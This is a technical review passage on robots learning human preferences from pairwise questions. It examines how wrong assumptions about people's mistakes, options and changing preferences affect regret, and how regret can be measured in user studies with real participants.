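After three answers, both robots choose the trajectory that most of the answers favour, so the average regret of the deployed trajectory is 0.22 for each. But average robot regret is 0.31 for the robot that assumes the correct error rate and 0.23 for the overconfident one, because the overconfident robot moves its belief further towards each answer and most answers are right. Overestimating people's accuracy can therefore lower robot regret without improving the robot's behaviour. When robots assume different error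 rates, the regret of the deployed trajectory is the safer comparison.

Overconfidence can do harm when the robot chooses its own questions. After one wrong answer, a robot that assumes the person's answers are 95% accurate treats the question as nearly settled and may move on to another feature. A robot that assumed 70% would have more reason to ask again.

The robot can also be wrong about when people make mistakes. The standard model assumes that mistakes become rare when one option is much better, but a person may press the wrong button however easy the question is. Suppose the dish-stacking robot is deciding between "wants it low" and "wants it high", starting from equal belief in each. A person who wants it low answers nine questions correctly, each with a reward difference of 0.5, and slips on one question with a difference of 5. Each answer shifts the logarithm of the odds by the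 reward difference, so the correct answers add 4.5 and the slip subtracts 5. The robot ends up only 38% confident that the person wants it low. If it had assumed a 10% chance of a mistake on every question, the ten answers would have counted equally and it would be more than 99.99% confident.

There is good evidence that people find close comparisons hard. When *DAPPER* (2025) asked people to compare very similar robot behaviours, they judged about 60% of the pairs indistinguishable. This result supports the standard model for close pairs, but it doesn't show how often people make mistakes on easy ones.

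Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark to test learning methods on different kinds of simulated teacher. The learner compares short segments of behaviour in two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. The six teachers are:

- one that always picks the segment with more reward
- one that makes mistakes by the standard choice model
- one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, regardless of the difference in reward
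- one that skips a question if neither segment earns enough reward
- one that calls segments with similar rewards equal
- a short-sighted one that gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it

The short-sighted teacher puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step segment. Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods with ten runs each. Both did fairly well with the teachers that always picked correctly, skipped questions or reported ties, but often did poorly with the two that made mistakes. On the four-legged walking task, skipping questions and reporting ties were even more useful than always picking a winner. In the walking tasks, the score was the agent's return divided by the return of an agent trained on the true reward. One minus that score is the relative regret if the agent trained on the true reward behaves optimally.

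Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when a robot learns from demonstrations and actions are continuous, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the robot's model of them and still lead the robot to badly wrong weights. However, their proof uses a person who deviates from the model at exactly the demonstrated actions, which they consider unlikely in practice.

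They also proved a more encouraging result for cases where the log-probability of an action is strongly concave in θ, with a curvature of at least c:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2 / c) × model error

Here θ̃ is the robot's estimate, and the model error is the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model. Together with the earlier limit on regret, this means that average regret is at most D × √(2 × model error / c), where D is the largest distance between the features of any two trajectories. Halving this limit requires a model with a quarter of the error.

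The condition fails for a single comparison of two trajectories when there are two or more features, because some changes in θ leave the difference in reward unchanged. Those changes don't affect the probability of the answer, so the curvature in those directions is zero. With a varied set of questions, the condition would probably hold on average.

Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how the world responds to their actions, or were still learning the task. They also had ten people land a simulated spacecraft, and these people tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers moved the model step by step towards those people's behaviour, the error in the learned reward fell, and they saw no sign that a small error in the model caused a very large error in the reward. They measured the error in the reward weights rather than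 regret, because in some environments a small error in the reward can lead to a large loss.

### Options the person did not consider

A robot also has to assume which options a person chose from. Suppose the tray robot shows A, B and C on one screen, but the person overlooks B and picks C. If the robot assumes they saw all three and made no mistake, it concludes they care only about smoothness, and robot regret rises from 0.14 to 0.18. If it knew they had compared only A and C, regret would fall to 0.06.

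Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of error with demonstrations in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from one set of paths across a grid containing lava, while the robot assumed the person was choosing from a different set. They tested five relationships between the two sets, with 24 cases of each. They measured regret as the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the correct set, so it can be negative.

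| Who has the best demonstration in their set | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Part of the person's set | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Both | Contains the person's set | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Both | Partly overlaps it | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| Robot only | Contains the person's set | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Robot only | Partly overlaps it | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero for every relationship, so the error often made no difference to the robot's behaviour. One case in the last row had a regret of 24.7 and accounts for half of the mean, so the mean is imprecise, but the result shows how badly the robot can go wrong. In this situation, the person's demonstration can be the worst path in the robot's assumed set. The robot then infers that the person likes lava and long routes, when the opposite is true.

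Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options to make this less likely, but a larger set doesn't always help. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. Regret in that test was 0.67.

A question with two options makes this error less likely, because the robot knows which options it showed. However, the person may still miss a difference between them, or compare both with something else they have in mind.

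### Preferences that change during questioning

The usual update gives early and late answers the same weight. Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the person cares only about speed, (1, 0), or only about smoothness, (0, 1). The person picks C over A in six questions, then gets impatient with slow trajectories and picks A in the next three. The robot still believes (0, 1) with 95% probability. Robot regret is 0.05 under the person's old weights but 0.95 under their new ones, so a researcher who kept scoring with the original θ\* would see hardly any problem.

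Counting each answer 0.8 times as much as the one after it would raise the belief in (1, 0) to 63% after the same nine answers. The robot would then deploy the compromise, B, and the person would lose 0.3 instead of 1. The drawback of discounting is that the robot never has more than five answers' worth of evidence, even if the person's preferences stay the same.

People may also discover what they like while they answer. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models a person who learns their own preferences from experience, and *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) finds evidence that ignoring such learning does harm. It also finds that a person who is still learning can be more informative than one whose behaviour is fixed, because changes in behaviour can distinguish reward functions that otherwise look the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning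 Agent* (2026) finds that general guarantees need further assumptions, since a learner may reveal too little about the options they like less.

A person's preferences can also change with the situation. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) represents a person's preferences as several modes, each with its own reward function, and models how the person switches between modes in response to other agents' behaviour.

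*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* simulates users whose bodies gradually adapt to an assistive device but whose preferences stay the same. The bodily change is 95% complete by question 200, and the robot gives recent measurements more weight.

### Whether rankings survive a wrong model

These errors don't always change how query strategies rank. In the first noise example, every trajectory that the robot would choose is equally noisy, so the full regret is 0.26 above the simulated regret for any strategy that compares only A, B and C, and the ranking of these strategies stays the same. More generally, a mismatch that changes each strategy's regret by at most δ can't reverse a gap larger than 2δ, so small differences between strategies are the least reliable.

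The ranking can reverse when noise varies between the trajectories. Take the room where the rug lies under A and C, and start again from the belief of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25:

| Question | Regret after the answer, user indifferent to noise | Regret after the answer, user who dislikes noise |
|---|---|---|
| "A or C" | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| "B or C" | 0.13 | 0 |

The usual simulation would favour "A or C", but "B or C" is better for the person who dislikes noise. Their answer to it leads the robot to the wrong weights, but those weights happen to produce the right behaviour in this room.

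Experiments give some support to the reply when the mismatch is in the pattern of mistakes. The maximum-regret robot of Wilde and colleagues assumed the wrong pattern but still clearly beat information gain on the task of crossing a building. Lee and colleagues found that strategies that asked about pairs with uncertain predictions beat random selection on the four-legged walking task. With the teacher that reported ties, these strategies received more ties than the others but still earned higher returns. However, Lee and colleagues compared the strategies on only one of their four tasks and report that the effects of design choices vary with the task.

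In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the starting belief that discarded misleading demonstrations beat the standard one with both simulated users and real people. The effect of explanations, however, reversed. They had made the standard method worse for simulated users who ignored every feature except the one the robot named, but they improved reward for people overall. One participant said that they "liked balancing" the features themselves, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature. The benefit of explanations depends on what people pay attention to, so a wrong assumption about attention was especially likely to affect that comparison.

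### Testing a ranking with different users

A researcher can check how far a ranking depends on the shared model by rerunning the comparison with users who break its assumptions. The robot and its query strategies stay the same, and only the simulated users change:

| Assumption | Simulated user who breaks it |
|---|---|
| The robot has every relevant feature | Also cares about a feature the robot can't measure, with a weak correlation to a known feature in some runs and a strong one in others |
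| Mistakes follow the standard model | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time however large the reward difference is, or makes mistakes more often than the robot assumes |
| The person considers everything on the screen | Overlooks one option in a larger set, or ignores a feature in some of the questions |
| Preferences are fixed | Changes weights gradually between questions 5 and 15 |

Lee and colleagues change one property of the teacher at a time, so they can tell which assumption caused a change in the results. Researchers can then test combinations, since a real person may both dislike noise and press the wrong button. They should increase each mismatch in steps from zero and report how large it has to be before the ranking reverses.

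For each user, the researcher scores the deployed trajectory with the full reward, including any feature missing from the robot's model. If the user's preferences change, the score should use their weights at the time the robot carries out the task.

Researchers should report the level at which regret settles as well as the number of questions needed to reach it, because even a fast strategy can leave a large loss when the robot's model is missing a feature. If the ranking of strategies reverses at a mismatch between model and person that real people could plausibly show, researchers should say for which users each strategy learns faster.

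## Measuring regret with real people

Calculating regret requires θ\*, which nobody knows for a real person. Wilde and colleagues (2021) therefore write that alignment and relative reward are "not applicable in user studies". Researchers who test robots with people have to assign participants a θ\*, estimate one, or measure something else.

### Two studies with a Fetch arm

Habibian and colleagues followed their simulations with two in-person studies, in which people taught a Fetch robot arm by answering its questions. Each person taught two versions of the robot. One version chose questions by information gain, and the other used the combined strategy, which is also meant to show the person what the robot has learned.

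In the first study, ten people taught both robots to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects onto shelves. For each task, each robot asked eight questions and then played back the best trajectory for the reward it had learned. Participants rated how well this trajectory matched their preferences, and the ratings for the two robots did not differ significantly (F(1,78) = 1.44, p = .233). But participants found the combined strategy's questions easier to answer, as the simulated users had.

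Habibian and colleagues conclude that the combined strategy learned as efficiently as information gain, but this test can't establish that. An F of 1.44 means the observed difference was 1.2 times its standard error, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 3.2 standard errors. That interval includes both zero and differences more than two and a half times the observed one. To show that two robots learn equally well, a researcher has to decide beforehand what difference would matter and then show that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero.

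The interval may also be too narrow, because the test must have treated several ratings from the same person as independent. It has 78 degrees of freedom, but would have only 9 if each person contributed one average score per robot.

Participants saw and rated the learned behaviour only after eight questions. If both robots had found a good trajectory by then, they would get similar ratings even if one had needed two questions and the other seven.

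In the second study, ten new people decided when to stop teaching the robot to stack dishes. They could deploy it after any question, up to twelve. Habibian and colleagues counted the robot as ready once its regret fell below 0.2, which usually took two to four questions. Participants never felt confident enough to deploy the information-gain robot, so they answered all twelve questions. They deployed the combined-strategy robot after about six. One participant changed preferences several times, so there was no clear point when the robot was ready.

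A sorting task in the same study helps explain the difference. Habibian and colleagues secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions, people who had taught the combined-strategy robot recognised that it had learned the right shelf and position but not the cup. With the information-gain robot, they were unsure about all three.

Unlike the gap between six and twelve questions, the claim that people deployed the robot soon after it was ready depends on a calculation of regret. The paper doesn't explain how Habibian and colleagues obtained the true weights of these ten people or why they chose 0.2 as the threshold. With a stricter threshold, six questions might have been just enough, or too few.

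Some ways of choosing the person's weights θ\* would make the result circular, such as using the robot's final estimate. If the tray robot misreads some answers and settles on (0, 1), its regret under those weights falls to zero, although a person with weights (0.6, 0.8) would lose 0.18. The curve would show how soon the estimate stopped changing, whether or not it was right.

### Assigning preferences

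The simplest way to know θ\* is to assign preferences to participants. Mirenzi and Admoni showed each of their 101 participants a picture of the correct table arrangement, which let them calculate robot regret exactly as in a simulation. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, participants learned that the robot should keep a mug upright and close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. They also saw three trajectories that the assigned reward function favoured.

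Experiments that assign preferences to participants include real people's mistakes and lapses of attention. But they can't show whether the robot's features cover what people care about, because the researcher builds the assigned preferences from those same features.

Participants may also not know the assigned weights as precisely as the calculation assumes. A picture of a table shows where the fork and the cup belong, but not whether misplacing the fork is worse than misplacing the cup. Many settings of θ have the same best arrangement, so participants have to guess how much each mistake matters.

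People also don't always follow the reward they are given. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robot behaviour. Each clip's total reward was displayed above it as a guide for close calls. In some comparisons, most of the volunteers preferred the clip with the lower reward because the one with the higher reward looked clumsy or indirect.

Suppose a researcher assigns the weights (0.6, 0.8), but the participant dislikes jerky movement so much that they answer as if their weights were (0, 1). The robot learns (0, 1) and deploys C. The researcher records a regret of 0.18, even though the robot correctly learned the weights that the participant's answers expressed. The researcher could check how closely participants follow the assigned weights by adding a few test questions where those weights clearly favour one option.

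### Estimating the weights in a separate session

To study people's own preferences, a researcher can ask each person a long series of questions, estimate their weights from the answers, and score the robots with the estimate, θ̂. These questions should not come from either of the competing strategies, because θ̂ might then be most accurate for the features that strategy tends to ask about.

Any error in θ̂ carries over into the regret. If the robot deploys ξ, the measured regret is θ̂ · [f(ξ_θ̂) − f(ξ)]. The true regret is at least θ\* · [f(ξ_θ̂) − f(ξ)], since the person's real favourite is worth at least as much to them as ξ_θ̂. Subtracting gives

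measured regret − true regret ≤ (θ̂ − θ\*) · [f(ξ_θ̂) − f(ξ)] ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖ × D

where D is the largest distance between the features of any two trajectories. Swapping θ̂ and θ\* gives the same limit in the other direction, so the measured value can be too high or too low by at most this amount. The limit also holds for robot regret, which is an average of such differences.

In the tray example, an alignment of 0.98 between θ̂ and θ\* therefore allows an error of up to 0.28, which is twice the robot regret before the first question.

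The table shows the regret a researcher would record for each deployed trajectory when the person's true weights are (0.6, 0.8):

| Weights used for scoring | Robot deploys A | Robot deploys B | Robot deploys C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the true weights | 0.38 | 0 | 0.18 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.18 | 0 | 0.38 |
| (0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0 |

Both wrong estimates have an alignment of 0.96. The first reverses the order of A and C. With the second, measured regret is zero for a robot that deploys C but always above zero for one that deploys the person's real favourite.

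Errors in θ̂ that average out to zero still raise the average measured regret. Suppose the session is equally likely to produce (1.0, 0.4) or (0.2, 1.2), which average to the true weights. (Neither has length 1, but that doesn't matter here.) A robot that correctly deploys B gets a measured regret of 0.02 with the first estimate and 0.22 with the second, so its average is 0.12, although its true regret is 0. This happens because the researcher compares B with the best trajectory under each estimate, and errors in the estimate can make another trajectory score higher than B.

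Comparing two robots is safer because the best possible reward cancels out. The remaining error is (θ̂ − θ\*) · [f(ξ_X) − f(ξ_Y)], where ξ_X and ξ_Y are the trajectories the two robots deploy, and it is zero if they deploy the same one. This cancellation doesn't help with a readiness threshold such as 0.2, which depends on the level of regret. To show the effect of the uncertainty, the researcher can draw many values of θ from the belief at the end of the long session, calculate regret treating each as the true weights, and report the range.

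### Held-out choices and ratings

Researchers can evaluate the robot without using θ\* by testing whether it predicts answers it didn't learn from, or by asking people to rate what it learned.

Wilde and colleagues did both in 2021 with a Fetch robot that serves drinks. Participants answered most questions by using a slider to show how strongly they preferred one trajectory over the other. After ten questions chosen by information gain, the robot predicted ten further answers significantly better than after ten random questions (p < .001). The difference in ratings of the final trajectory was less certain (p ≈ .05).

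In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) had ten people teach a robot a version of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9, without telling the robot, and then answered 15 questions for each of three methods. Two methods used a flexible model of the reward, and the third assumed that the reward was linear in the shot's speed and angle.

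| Method | Held-out answers predicted | Mean rating of the learned shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible model, information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Flexible model, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear model, information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

The bottom two methods predicted answers equally well, but people rated the linear model's shots lower. A linear reward is always highest at the edge of the available speeds and angles, so the robot never aimed at targets in the middle. The held-out set also had only five questions, so each person's accuracy could change only in steps of 20 percentage points.

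Unusually, this task allowed regret to be measured with people's own preferences. If someone's best target is worth 9 points and the robot hits one worth 6, the regret is 3 points. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues calculated regret only in their simulations. For the real robot they used ratings, which also covered shots that missed every target.

Ratings come closer than predictions to measuring the regret of the deployed trajectory, but people's standards can drift. Hirota and colleagues asked participants to rate the robot's best trajectory after every five pieces of feedback. When people taught the robot through language, its average rating fell between the fifth and tenth pieces of feedback. They suggest that the early average may have been too high by chance, since there were only ten participants, or that people were more lenient when they had seen fewer trajectories.

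A researcher could reduce this drift by saving the trajectories from every stage and having people rate them together at the end, in random order. If people also rated trajectories that are best for other weights drawn from the belief, the researcher could calculate a rough equivalent of robot regret, which isn't possible with ratings of the deployed trajectory alone.

### Choosing between the learned trajectory and alternatives

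Asking people to choose between options avoids the drift in rating scales. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) cites several studies in which people's preferences were more reliable than their numerical scores. Exoskeletons, powered frames that move or support the wearer's legs, suit this test because only the wearer knows which gait is comfortable.

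In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019), three people each tried 20 gaits that differed in step length. They then ranked gaits without knowing which ones the algorithm favoured, and all three rankings matched what it had learned. If each person ranked three gaits, the chance of three matches by guessing would be 1 in 216. The matches are good evidence that the algorithm learned the order of those gaits, but they don't show how much comfort a wearer would lose by using the second-best one.

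*Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) used a different check. After 12 comparisons and a rest, participants compared the assistance pattern they had chosen with altered versions of it. If they still prefer the original, there is probably no better pattern close by in the directions tested, but the check would miss a much better pattern further away. The size of the alteration also matters, since people may not feel a small one and will easily reject a large one.

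People's choices between two robots' trajectories can also give a rough estimate of the difference in regret between the robots. Under the standard choice model, if people choose one trajectory over the other with probability P, its reward is higher by ln(P / (1 − P)). In Basu and colleagues' driving study, people chose the trajectory learned from richer questions 74% of the time, a difference of about 1.05. One unit is the difference in reward at which people pick the better option 73% of the time. The conversion assumes that everyone has the same difference in reward and makes mistakes at the same rate, and it doesn't show how far either robot is from the best trajectory.

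If there are few trajectories, the researcher can find a person's favourite without estimating any weights. Hirota and colleagues' user study had 32 trajectories, so a knockout tournament of 31 comparisons would identify the favourite of anyone who answered consistently. The share of people with zero regret is then the share whose favourite the robot deploys.

### Whether simulated rankings hold with people

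Several user studies repeat a comparison that the same researchers, or an earlier version of the same project, had made in simulation.

| Comparison | In simulation | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain or random questions, answered with a slider (Wilde and colleagues) | Information gain better on alignment and relative reward | Information gain better at prediction; ratings borderline |
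| Information gain or random questions, with a flexible reward model (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues) | Information gain better at prediction and on regret | Information gain better at prediction and on ratings |
| Active or random choice of trajectories for language feedback (Hirota and colleagues) | Active better on prediction and reward | Active slightly higher on ratings, not significant |
| CRED or earlier methods | CRED better | CRED better on correlation with the assigned reward |
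| Slider or ordinary choices (Wilde and colleagues) | Slider better on alignment and relative reward | Slider better at prediction; no significant difference in ratings |

None of these rankings reversed, but some of the studies with people were weak tests. Hirota and colleagues' participants gave feedback on 20 of only 32 trajectories. If neither strategy repeats a trajectory, two sets of 20 must share at least eight, so active and random selection couldn't differ much. The simulations used 50 questions and hundreds of trajectories, and Hirota and colleagues say this difference probably explains the weaker result.

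In the slider study's simulations with information gain, the slider raised relative reward only from 0.97 to 1. People would have had trouble noticing such a small difference in the robot's behaviour in a single trajectory.

Researchers also use simulation results to decide which strategies to test with people. The 2026 study of *CRED* left out one baseline because it had performed about as well as another in simulation, so the study couldn't show whether the two would have performed differently with people. Wilde and colleagues simulated both maximum-regret querying and information gain. With slider answers, maximum-regret querying finished with lower alignment than information gain (0.76 against 0.86), but both found the optimal trajectory. Their user study tested only information gain and random questions, so it doesn't show whether people would be as satisfied with maximum-regret querying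 as with information gain.

Studies with people sometimes give the robot an easier problem than simulations do. The new starting belief in *Asking Smarter Questions* kept its advantage with people, but the researchers told the robot which features the demonstrations had neglected. In the main simulations, the robot had to work this out and sometimes got it wrong. The result with people therefore supports how the robot uses this information, but doesn't show that the robot can work it out on its own.

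Mirenzi and Admoni's study is the largest, and it measured both alignment and regret. Participants chose the pairs of arrangements themselves but couldn't see what the co-teacher taught, so in two conditions the robot began each of their rounds by showing what it had learned. It either summarised its average belief or made the statement that would best correct the teacher's mistaken idea of what it knew. In simulation, corrective statements led to faster learning than summaries.

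With people, corrective statements also produced higher final alignment than summaries or no statements. They reduced regret more than no statements did, but not significantly more than summaries did (p = .476). Measuring only alignment would have suggested that the ranking from simulation held, but the regret results support only part of it.

The same study included two conditions in which the robot chose its own questions, but the paper doesn't analyse them. In simulation, a robot choosing its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per feature to reach an alignment of 0.8, twice as many as a robot with an ideal teacher. It therefore remains unclear whether a robot also learns faster from real teachers than by choosing its own questions.

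The differences between conditions were small compared with the variation between people. Corrective statements lowered regret by 0.24 standard deviations of the paired differences compared with no statements, and by 0.07 compared with summaries. A study needs roughly (2.8 / d)² people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the 5% significance level, which is about 136 people for the larger effect and 1,600 for the smaller one. Most of the other studies had between 10 and 18 participants, and a study with ten people can reliably detect only effects of about 1 or larger.
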